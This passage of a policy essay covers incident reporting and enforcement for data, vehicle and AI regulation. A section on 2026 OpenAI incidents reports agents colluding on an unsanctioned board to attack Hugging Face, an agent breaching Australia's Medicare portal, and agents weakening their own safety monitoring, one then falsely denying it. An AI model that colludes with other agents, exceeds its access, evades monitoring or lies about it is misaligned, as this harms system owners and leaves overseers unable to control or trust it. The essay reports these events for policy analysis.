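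That last result is odd, since an unnecessary letter can hardly cause a theft. People who get many letters may stop reading them. The letters may also prompt more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would have missed, in which case the laws would be working better than they appear to. Either way, Kesari's results support telling a regulator about trivial incidents without notifying the public of them, which is roughly what the GDPR does now.

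### One form or fewer reports

The Data Omnibus would change breach reporting in three ways, and they differ a good deal in what the authorities would lose.

#### A single entry point

One cyberattack can fall under several EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act added its own reporting deadline on 11 September 2026, so a company that sells software used alongside medical devices may now face four deadlines for the same incident, according to Chatzitheodorou in *Four clocks, one incident*. Chatzitheodorou thinks the bigger problem than timing is that the first report may become the official record, and lawyers and regulators will compare everything the company says later with it.

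The European Commission wanted companies to fill in one form on an EU portal, which would pass the information to every authority entitled to it. Each authority would keep its powers and receive the same facts, so this is simplification in the strict sense. It might also improve the response to attacks, since the people who write the reports are often the ones trying to stop the attack.

The Commission's estimate of the savings depends almost entirely on how many incidents companies report. It assumed that a report takes 12 hours of staff time, or about €440, and that the portal would halve this. In 2024 the EU's cybersecurity agency collected 1,340 incident reports:

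1,340 reports × €440 × 50% = €294,800 a year

The Commission also did the calculation for a world in which companies report everything. It took 160,000 organisations covered by the EU's main cybersecurity law and, from a survey by the internet security company Cloudflare, 1.18 incidents per organisation per year:

160,000 × 1.18 = 188,800 incidents

188,800 × €440 × 50% ≈ €41.5 million a year

The second saving is 141 times the first, but it is hypothetical because it assumes that companies report all 188,800 incidents, and they now file only 1,340 reports. If the portal led them to report every incident, at €220 each, they would spend €41.5 million, about 70 times what they spend now. The extra reports could be worth the money, but they would raise companies' costs.

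The cybersecurity law covers only significant incidents, while the survey asked about incidents more generally, and several countries had not yet written the law into national legislation in 2024. The two counts therefore don't show that companies hide 99% of reportable incidents. But the Commission regards under-reporting as a long-standing problem and blames it partly on complicated forms. If it is right, the best argument for the portal is that authorities would hear about more attacks.

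Member states rejected the EU portal. The Council's position would instead create an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). By the Commission's figures, this would cost governments more. Building national portals would cost about €15 million in total, compared with €6 million for one EU portal, and running them would take 54 to 108 staff instead of 8.

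Some countries already have a portal and don't want to rebuild it, as Luxembourg explained in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Denmark said it had "benefited greatly" from its national portal and would have liked one for the whole EU, but found no support among the other governments. A company that operates only in Denmark will lose little from the Council's version, but a company attacked in ten countries may still have to use ten portals unless the promised rules on cross-border reports prevent this.

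#### An extra day

The Commission also proposed to extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours. A Council draft in early June went back to 72 hours, which Austria, Finland and Spain supported, while Belgium, Czechia, Poland and Sweden wanted 96. Poland argued that companies under time pressure report incidents defensively before they know whether the law applies, and that this is worst when a breach happens just before a weekend. The Council's October position returned to 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

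The change probably matters little. Hickman (2026), a lawyer at White & Case, expects it to make "very little difference for most companies", because the first report will be vague anyway and the details will follow. Serious delays are much longer than a day. In 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a €475,000 fine for Booking.com, which had reported a theft of customers' data 22 days late.

#### A higher threshold

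Under the Commission's proposal, a company would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to put people at high risk. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus package* calls this a notable change from the current rule, which requires a company to report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

The strongest support for the higher threshold and longer deadline comes from the authorities that receive the reports. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS backed both, saying they would cut the burden "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data". They opposed other parts of the same bill, so their support was not automatic. Regulators that no longer have to process thousands of reports of minor breaches, such as misdirected letters, can spend more time on serious ones, such as stolen medical records.

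Even so, regulators would lose a useful check. Companies now report many breaches they consider moderately risky, and the regulator can tell them that the risk is high and the victims need a warning. Under the new threshold, companies would report only the breaches they already consider serious enough to tell the victims about. A company that played down a breach would notify neither the regulator nor the victims.

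Regulators might also miss patterns. Suppose 300 clinics use the same appointment software, and a fault makes each clinic send one patient's details to the wrong person. No clinic has a high-risk breach, but the regulator would want to know about the fault.

Austria and Estonia suggested a threshold between the two, such as "impactful risk", though companies would then have to work out what that means. A more practical proposal in the June draft was for the EDPB to publish lists of situations that are and aren't likely to create a high risk. Companies could also send the regulator a yearly count of their smaller breaches, by cause. The GDPR already requires them to keep an internal record of every breach, so a count would take little work and still give regulators most of what they need to spot a common fault.

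### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Road safety shows what authorities can do with more standardised reports. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human supervises.

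A company must report a sufficiently severe crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system caused the crash. The company therefore can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver, and the 30-second window covers cases where the system switched itself off just before the collision. Outsiders can check most of the reporting triggers, such as a death, an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital.

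NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They also don't have to report a driverless car's minor bump if it caused less than $1,000 of damage. The longer deadline and the exemption for bumps look like reasonable simplification. The towing exemption loses more useful information, because a car that can't drive away has usually been in a real collision, and a driver-assistance system that keeps causing such collisions may eventually kill someone.

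#### What the reports have been good for

The reports have led to investigations of specific faults. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after a series of minor, low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A regulator looking only at serious injuries would have missed that pattern.

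Researchers have also used the reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo employs the lead researchers, but the reporting duty lets other people check the crashes against NHTSA's public data instead of relying on the company's own list.

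The comparison also needed the number of miles driven, which NHTSA's crash data don't include but Waymo published voluntarily. If one company reports 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 5 in one million, the second has a crash rate five times as high, but the first will look ten times worse in a list of reports. Requiring companies to report their mileage would cost almost nothing.

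Reporting also depends on what the manufacturer knows. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it said Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device deployed, which happens in only about 18% of crashes that police record. Manufacturers whose cars send back less data will hear about even fewer crashes, and may appear safer than Tesla as a result. Tesla has also asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so the public can often see that a crash happened but not how.

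Some dangerous behaviour never causes a crash. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The district knew this from cameras on its buses. The crash order didn't apply because the cars hit nobody. Waymo recalled the software in December.

#### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

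Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day, as the order required, but left the dragging out of both that report and its follow-up. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to show a video and let the regulators see for themselves. The internet connection was poor, some of the regulators didn't see the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad judgement and hostility towards regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive them.

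California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report.

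Those payments total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

The omission came to light because a video existed and two agencies compared what they knew. If Cruise had reported to only one agency and that agency had relied on the written form, the omission might have gone unnoticed much longer. A later deadline wouldn't have helped, since Cruise's staff knew the essential fact within a day. The case also supports Chatzitheodorou's warning about first reports, because Cruise's worst legal trouble came from what it had written, not from the crash.

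### Reporting duties for general AI

The AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will have to report them to national authorities, but in practice not before December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report them to the AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

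The provider of a high-risk AI system has to report harm once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The American crash order is stricter, because a carmaker has to report a crash even if it is sure that its software was not at fault. An AI provider can spend a long time deciding whether its software was to blame before it has to report. If a hiring tool discriminates, the provider may never find out, because the evidence is in its customers' records.

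California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), if this leads to death or injury;
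- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four categories require actual harm, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the last could cover a near miss, and it requires the developer to judge how strongly strange behaviour indicates a possible catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

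#### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

A series of incidents at OpenAI is a first test of these laws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

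In June, another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

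Most of what the public knows therefore comes from OpenAI's publications and from METR. None of it appears to come from a mandatory incident report. OpenAI may have filed confidential reports in California or Brussels, but outsiders would not know.

It is unclear whether the laws required any reports. The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, so it would be reportable under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a catastrophic risk. The same is true of the Medicare breach. The agent that weakened the monitoring and then denied it fits the fourth definition best. OpenAI said that behaviour could have been harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A developer that isn't sure what happened can easily conclude that it has nothing to report.

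European law might have covered more. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, interprets the AI Act as requiring a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, and it is uncertain how far that includes a developer's internal tests outside Europe.

Ordinary data breach laws have a different gap. They place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which in the Medicare case was an Australian public body. That body couldn't report a break-in it hadn't noticed. The company whose agent broke in knew, or could have known, but breach laws are designed for criminal intruders who will never report themselves, not for companies with compliance staff who could.

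To close this gap, an AI company that discovers its agent has entered someone else's system without permission should have to tell the owner within, say, three days, whether or not anyone suffered a loss. The company wouldn't have to judge whether the incident posed a catastrophic risk. The owner could then check what the agent saw or changed. In Australia, that check had to wait until September. Companies may object that agents make many trivial mistakes, such as opening a page they shouldn't. The rule could exempt cases in which the agent saw nothing private and changed nothing, provided the company kept a record that a regulator could inspect.

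Lawsuits may reveal more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, neither of which METR could do. But lawsuits are a slow way to find out about dangers, and the state could sue over this attack only because it was already public.

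OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing so much. A company that had said nothing might have avoided both the embarrassment and the lawsuit, and competitors have probably noticed. Voluntary disclosure may therefore become rarer as incidents become more serious. A legal duty to report would put all developers in the same position, and could further encourage honesty if prompt, complete reports reduced the penalty for the incident.

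### Public databases of AI incidents

Until mandatory reports accumulate, researchers have to rely mostly on databases compiled from the news. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm or near-harm and group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. AI use also grew, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, from 100 million to 300 million, so total incidents divided by ChatGPT users fell by about half. But ChatGPT is a poor stand-in for all AI, and nobody has a good figure for how often people use AI in hiring, medicine or policing, so the rate of incidents per use could have risen or fallen.

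The count also depends on what journalists cover. They will report on a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but probably not on a tool that quietly rejects qualified applicants. The databases' editors can more easily find incidents in English-speaking countries and at famous companies. When AI became a popular subject after 2022, reporters presumably started to cover failures they would once have ignored.

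Incident counts measure harm poorly because one entry may stand for one victim or for thousands. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a lawyer's embarrassment over a fake court citation can each count as a single incident, so a law that prevented only the scandal would reduce the total by one.

For these reasons, nobody can use the databases to show that an AI law has reduced harm. They are more useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen and how it happened. For example, we can't calculate an error rate from the 14 known wrongful arrests after face recognition matches, but these cases are enough to show that police repeatedly treated a resemblance as proof.

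## Bans, fines and lawsuits

Incident reports reduce harm only if someone acts on them, and companies take any rule more seriously when they are likely to be penalised for breaking it. Suppose a rule costs €100,000 to follow and the fine for breaking it is €1 million. If the chance of a fine is 3%, the expected fine is €30,000, and a company that cares only about money will break the rule. Doubling the fine wouldn't change its decision, but raising the chance to 12% would. A ban can go further and take a product off the market, provided the authorities can reach the seller.

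### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted about 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

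Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* had AI models examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and estimated 65%, or about 3 million. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million images may have been legal.

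| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares the bikini picture and requests surge |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | X restricts image requests to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | X announces a block on images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
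| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case, without a finding on the images |

X therefore changed its conduct within about two weeks, long before any regulator had ruled on it. The fix was incomplete, because the block didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, and Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, mentions reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images on 15 January. Several governments were investigating, victims were protesting in public, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, so we can't tell which of these pressures made X act.

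#### The missing risk assessment

Regulators were able to act without a new AI law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission said it would examine whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom is investigating whether X met a similar duty under the UK's Online Safety Act. Authorities also opened a GDPR case, according to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026).

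Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the DSA assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

The Commission can find the omission by reading X's own reports, so it doesn't have to establish who requested each image or what X's managers knew. But X can dispute whether the duty covered Grok, and the Commission still hasn't reached a decision after more than ten months. A compliant report is also unlikely to have prevented the scandal, because X had called child abuse material a low risk and would probably have said the same of Grok. The assessment duty gave regulators grounds for a case, but the quick change seems to have come from public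 pressure and the threat of enforcement.

The separate app shows the limits of the British law. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act only partly covers AI chatbots. It applies most clearly when users share what the chatbot makes, as they did on X.

### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The Council and Parliament responded to the scandal by adding a ban to the AI Omnibus, so a bill meant to simplify the AI Act also added a substantive rule to it. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw "a lacuna in the law". Until then, EU law had dealt with such deepfakes indirectly, mainly through privacy and transparency rules.

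The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, except for uses that national law permits, such as police work and safety testing. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties.

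#### The safe harbour

The legislators prohibited two kinds of system. The first is a system whose purpose is to make such pictures, for example an app that advertises "undressing". The second is a general system where the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. They did not ban the capability alone because almost any good image generator could make these pictures if its developer did nothing to stop it, so such a ban would have outlawed ordinary products.

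Under the EU's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers can clean their training data, train the model to refuse, filter its output and watch for abuse. They must allow for users who try to get round the safeguards without significant technical changes, and must respond to reports that users have succeeded. A provider has therefore not necessarily broken the law if its filter fails once, but it probably has if it knows users can defeat the filter by writing their request in another language and does nothing about it.

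An official can test a safeguard against banned images by typing in requests and seeing what comes out, which is a better test than asking whether the company has written a risk assessment. But a few prompts can't show whether the safeguard works 99% of the time or 99.99%. Over a million attempts, those rates would let through 10,000 images or 100. The provider's test results and abuse logs would show the difference, so enforcing even a ban depends partly on record-keeping.

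#### What the ban leaves out

The ban would still allow much of what Grok made. It excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it doesn't cover a fake image of a colleague in a bikini, however humiliating. The research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the Grok images it studied from the week to 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. The DSA and the GDPR remain the main EU protection against many of those images.

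The AI Act also doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate is instead subject to criminal law, and a 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images. The ban works before an image is made, by making the app harder to find.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe should have enforced its existing rules instead of adding more. This objection is strong for Grok on X, because the DSA already applied and the Commission had not finished using it. It is much weaker for small websites that only make fake nude images of people. They are far too small for the DSA's risk assessment duties, and before December no EU rule prohibited the product itself.

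#### The first days

The EU's ban on AI nudification took effect on 2 December 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research that Green members of Parliament commissioned from a German think tank. Only one site, under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Austrian Green politician Lena Schilling, herself a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras" (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

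The EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent has been in force for only an afternoon, so it is too early to judge. The Commission is also still consulting on guidelines for it, until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But even without guidelines, the ban clearly covers sites whose whole purpose is undressing people.

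The operators of nudification tools may be anonymous or abroad, so the European Commission has also approached companies it can reach. It used its powers under the Digital Services Act to send Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they stop these tools from spreading, Dosi reports in *App di nudificazione, l'Ue chiede conto a Google, Apple e Meta* (2026). Direct pressure on operators can also work. In Australia, three nudification sites with about 100,000 Australian visits a month withdrew from the country after an official warning, Al Jazeera reported in *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025).

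Removing the apps would leave the underlying models available. AI Forensics audited apps hosted on Hugging Face and found that only 3% of them moderated their output, although the platform's rules forbid non-consensual sexual images. The Next Web points out that if a regulator bans one app, someone can build another on the same model. Building an app takes more effort than downloading one, however, which will deter many casual users.

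### Which duties attract GDPR fines

The GDPR has a much longer enforcement record than the AI Act. By January 2026, regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines under it, according to DLA Piper's annual survey. In *The GDPR enforcement fines at glance* (2022), Jukka Ruohonen and Kalle Hjerppe found that regulators' decisions most often cited the articles on the general principles of data protection, the legal grounds for using data, and security. The law firm CMS's public list included 2,245 fines by March 2025, more than two-thirds of them for breaches in the same three areas.

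| Duty | Maximum fine | How often regulators fine it |
|---|---|---|
| General principles and legal ground | €20m or 4% of turnover | Most often |
| Security | €10m or 2% | Very often |
| Informing people and respecting their rights | €20m or 4% | Often |
| Reporting breaches | €10m or 2% | Occasionally |
| Records and impact assessments | €10m or 2% | Rarely alone |

CMS has no separate heading for missing records or impact assessments, so a fine that partly concerns them is listed under another heading. Some fines are solely for a missing assessment. In 2020, for example, the Finnish regulator fined a water company €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without an impact assessment.

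Regulators can impose very different fines for violating different duties within one case. In December 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a breach that had exposed about 29 million Facebook accounts. The fine consisted of €240 million for designing the product without adequate data protection, €8 million for an incomplete breach report and €3 million for failing to document the breach properly.

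#### Why rare fines don't make a duty useless

Regulators seldom punish companies for missing records or assessments, but that doesn't show these requirements are just paperwork. Regulators learn about many cases from complaints, and people complain about what they notice, such as unwanted adverts or an ignored request, while missing records go unnoticed outside the company.

Records and assessments may also help in ways that statistics on fines don't show. If an investigator learns from a shop's records that it sent customers' data to an advertiser, the regulator will fine the shop for the unlawful sharing, and the records won't appear in the statistics. If an assessment leads the shop not to share the data, there is no breach to punish. And a regulator that has already proved unlawful sharing gains little by adding a charge for bad paperwork, which carries half the maximum penalty. The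 lower maximum can't be the whole explanation, though, because regulators often issue fines for poor security, which has the same limit.

Statistics on fines can't settle whether the records help. Regulators could answer that question better by noting, for each investigation, whether they used the company's records and whether they learned anything new from them.

Outside the GDPR, regulators have more directly punished failures to provide information. The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch notes in *Sexualized images on X*. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The provider introduced age checks.

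#### How likely is a fine?

The privacy group noyb calculated that about 1.3% of GDPR cases before European data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 led to a fine. Not every case should end in one, since many complaints are trivial or mistaken and an authority may get a company to fix the problem without a fine. But a company that expects a fine to be this unlikely has little financial reason to spend much on compliance.

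A fine can change a widely used product. In January 2022 the French regulator announced that it had fined Google €150 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. That April Google introduced a "reject all" button, first in France and then more widely in Europe. The regulator could check that Google had corrected the design because anyone could see it.

### What inspections change

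The best evidence on enforcement comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business, though a study of this size could have missed small effects. Both groups were under the same rules, so the difference came from the inspections rather than the text of the law. A government can therefore increase injuries by cutting inspections, even if it leaves the safety rules unchanged.

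The result may not carry over fully to AI, because a safety inspector can see that a saw has no guard but can't see bias in a hiring model. New York's inspectors, for example, missed most of the potential violations at the companies they reviewed.

Competent checks of software can also work without a fine. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how officials found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a proven age could still see pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed the flaw immediately when they raised it. The flaw was unrelated to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation, so it might have lasted much longer without the investigation.

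### Private lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois relies less on inspectors and more on private lawsuits. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to publish a policy on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, and to get written consent before they collect it. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any further loss.

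Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over its use of face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photos, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November, Facebook said it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several. Other companies have kept features out of Illinois. For example, Google didn't offer residents its tool for matching selfies with famous paintings.

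The law also produced lawsuits that are hard to justify. Many concerned employees who had knowingly clocked in with a fingerprint and lost nothing, but whose employer had not obtained the required written consent. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers.

In August 2024 the legislature limited damages to one payment per person for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. An employee who scans a finger twice a day for 250 days could previously have claimed $500,000 for the year, and can now claim $1,000. Under this limit, White Castle's maximum would have been $47.5 million, at $5,000 for each worker.

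The amendment kept the duty and reduced the penalty, as the AI Omnibus did for mid-sized companies. A restaurant with 50 employees no longer risks bankruptcy over a missing form. Illinois's reduced penalty still seems large enough to deter the most serious violations, since a company that secretly scanned the faces of a million residents would owe at least $1 billion.

### Clearview AI and unpaid fines

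Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos from websites and social media and sells police a tool for searching them by face. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France, the Netherlands and the UK have fined it for doing this without a legal ground. The total is about €100 million, including extra penalties that France imposed when Clearview didn't comply.

Clearview has not paid the EU fines. It has no office or assets in the EU, and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. It won a challenge to the UK's right to fine it in 2023, but lost in a higher tribunal in October 2025. The GDPR applies to foreign companies like Clearview, but a regulator needs a practical way to make them pay.

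American lawsuits achieved more. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under the Illinois law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide. It couldn't afford a large cash payment in a separate class action, so the settlement a judge approved in 2025 gave the victims a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. Police can still use the tool in most states.

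European regulators can reach Clearview's customers more easily than Clearview itself. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the country's police about €250,000 for using the tool unlawfully. This is a good reason to keep duties on deployers as well as providers, since the organisation that uses a foreign system is usually based in Europe.

Even companies with a European headquarters can delay payment for years. The Irish regulator has collected only a small fraction of the billions of euros in fines it has imposed on technology companies, mainly because they have appealed. Totals of fines imposed, such as €7.1 billion, are therefore much higher than what companies have paid.

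### Keeping the law but enforcing it less

The American retreat from disparate-impact cases shows how much a government can change without amending a statute. After President Trump's order of April 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, told its staff to close, by the end of September, complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department went further and deleted its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

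Applicants can still sue for themselves. Derek Mobley says Workday's software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs, and in May 2025 a federal judge let older applicants nationwide join his age discrimination case. Workday denies discriminating. But applicants have to suspect the software before they can sue, and they normally can't demand an employer's hiring records until a lawsuit is under way. The commission can demand those records while it investigates a complaint.

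Agencies can also undo past cases. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. Some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr accepted an order not to sell any service for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission reopened and cancelled the order, finding that the original complaint didn't show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

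The case against Rytr was not strong. As a dissenting commissioner noted in 2024, the complaint didn't allege that anyone had posted a review the tool had drafted. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as helping people who find writing difficult. But the commission could have replaced the order with a narrower one, such as a limit on how many reviews a subscriber could generate. The EU's deepfake ban takes that narrower approach and holds the maker of a general tool responsible for foreseeable misuse only if its safeguards are inadequate.

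State governments may fill part of the gap, as California is trying to do with its lawsuit against OpenAI. They can't fully replace federal agencies because many have few specialists and each can protect mainly its own residents.

### The AI Office's new powers

The EU, by contrast, has given more power to its AI Office, which began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026. The office alone supervises Grok, both because the same corporate group makes Grok and its underlying model and because Grok is built into one of the largest platforms.

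The office can make a company's promises legally binding, so that breaking them is itself an offence. It can also recover the cost of its investigations from companies that have broken the law, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. If a national authority asks it to act on a system that only the office supervises, the office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it refuses.

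The Commission first used the new powers a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies, when it demanded information from major developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv about the demand but didn't name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The notification isn't public, but the report suggests that the reporting duty for general-purpose models had some effect.

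These are early steps, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the Act so far. The inspection evidence suggests that requests for information can be valuable if the office has people who can judge the answers. The legislators wrote in a recital that the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff, but a recital doesn't guarantee any money. Vergnolle also notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce its platform rules less strictly.

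The AI Office would face two further obstacles if it investigated Grok. The European Union uses a platform's DSA risk assessment as the starting point for AI built into the largest platforms, but X's reports didn't assess Grok. Officials also need the company's consent to use information from a DSA investigation to enforce the AI Act. If X refused, the office would have to request documents that other Commission officials already had.
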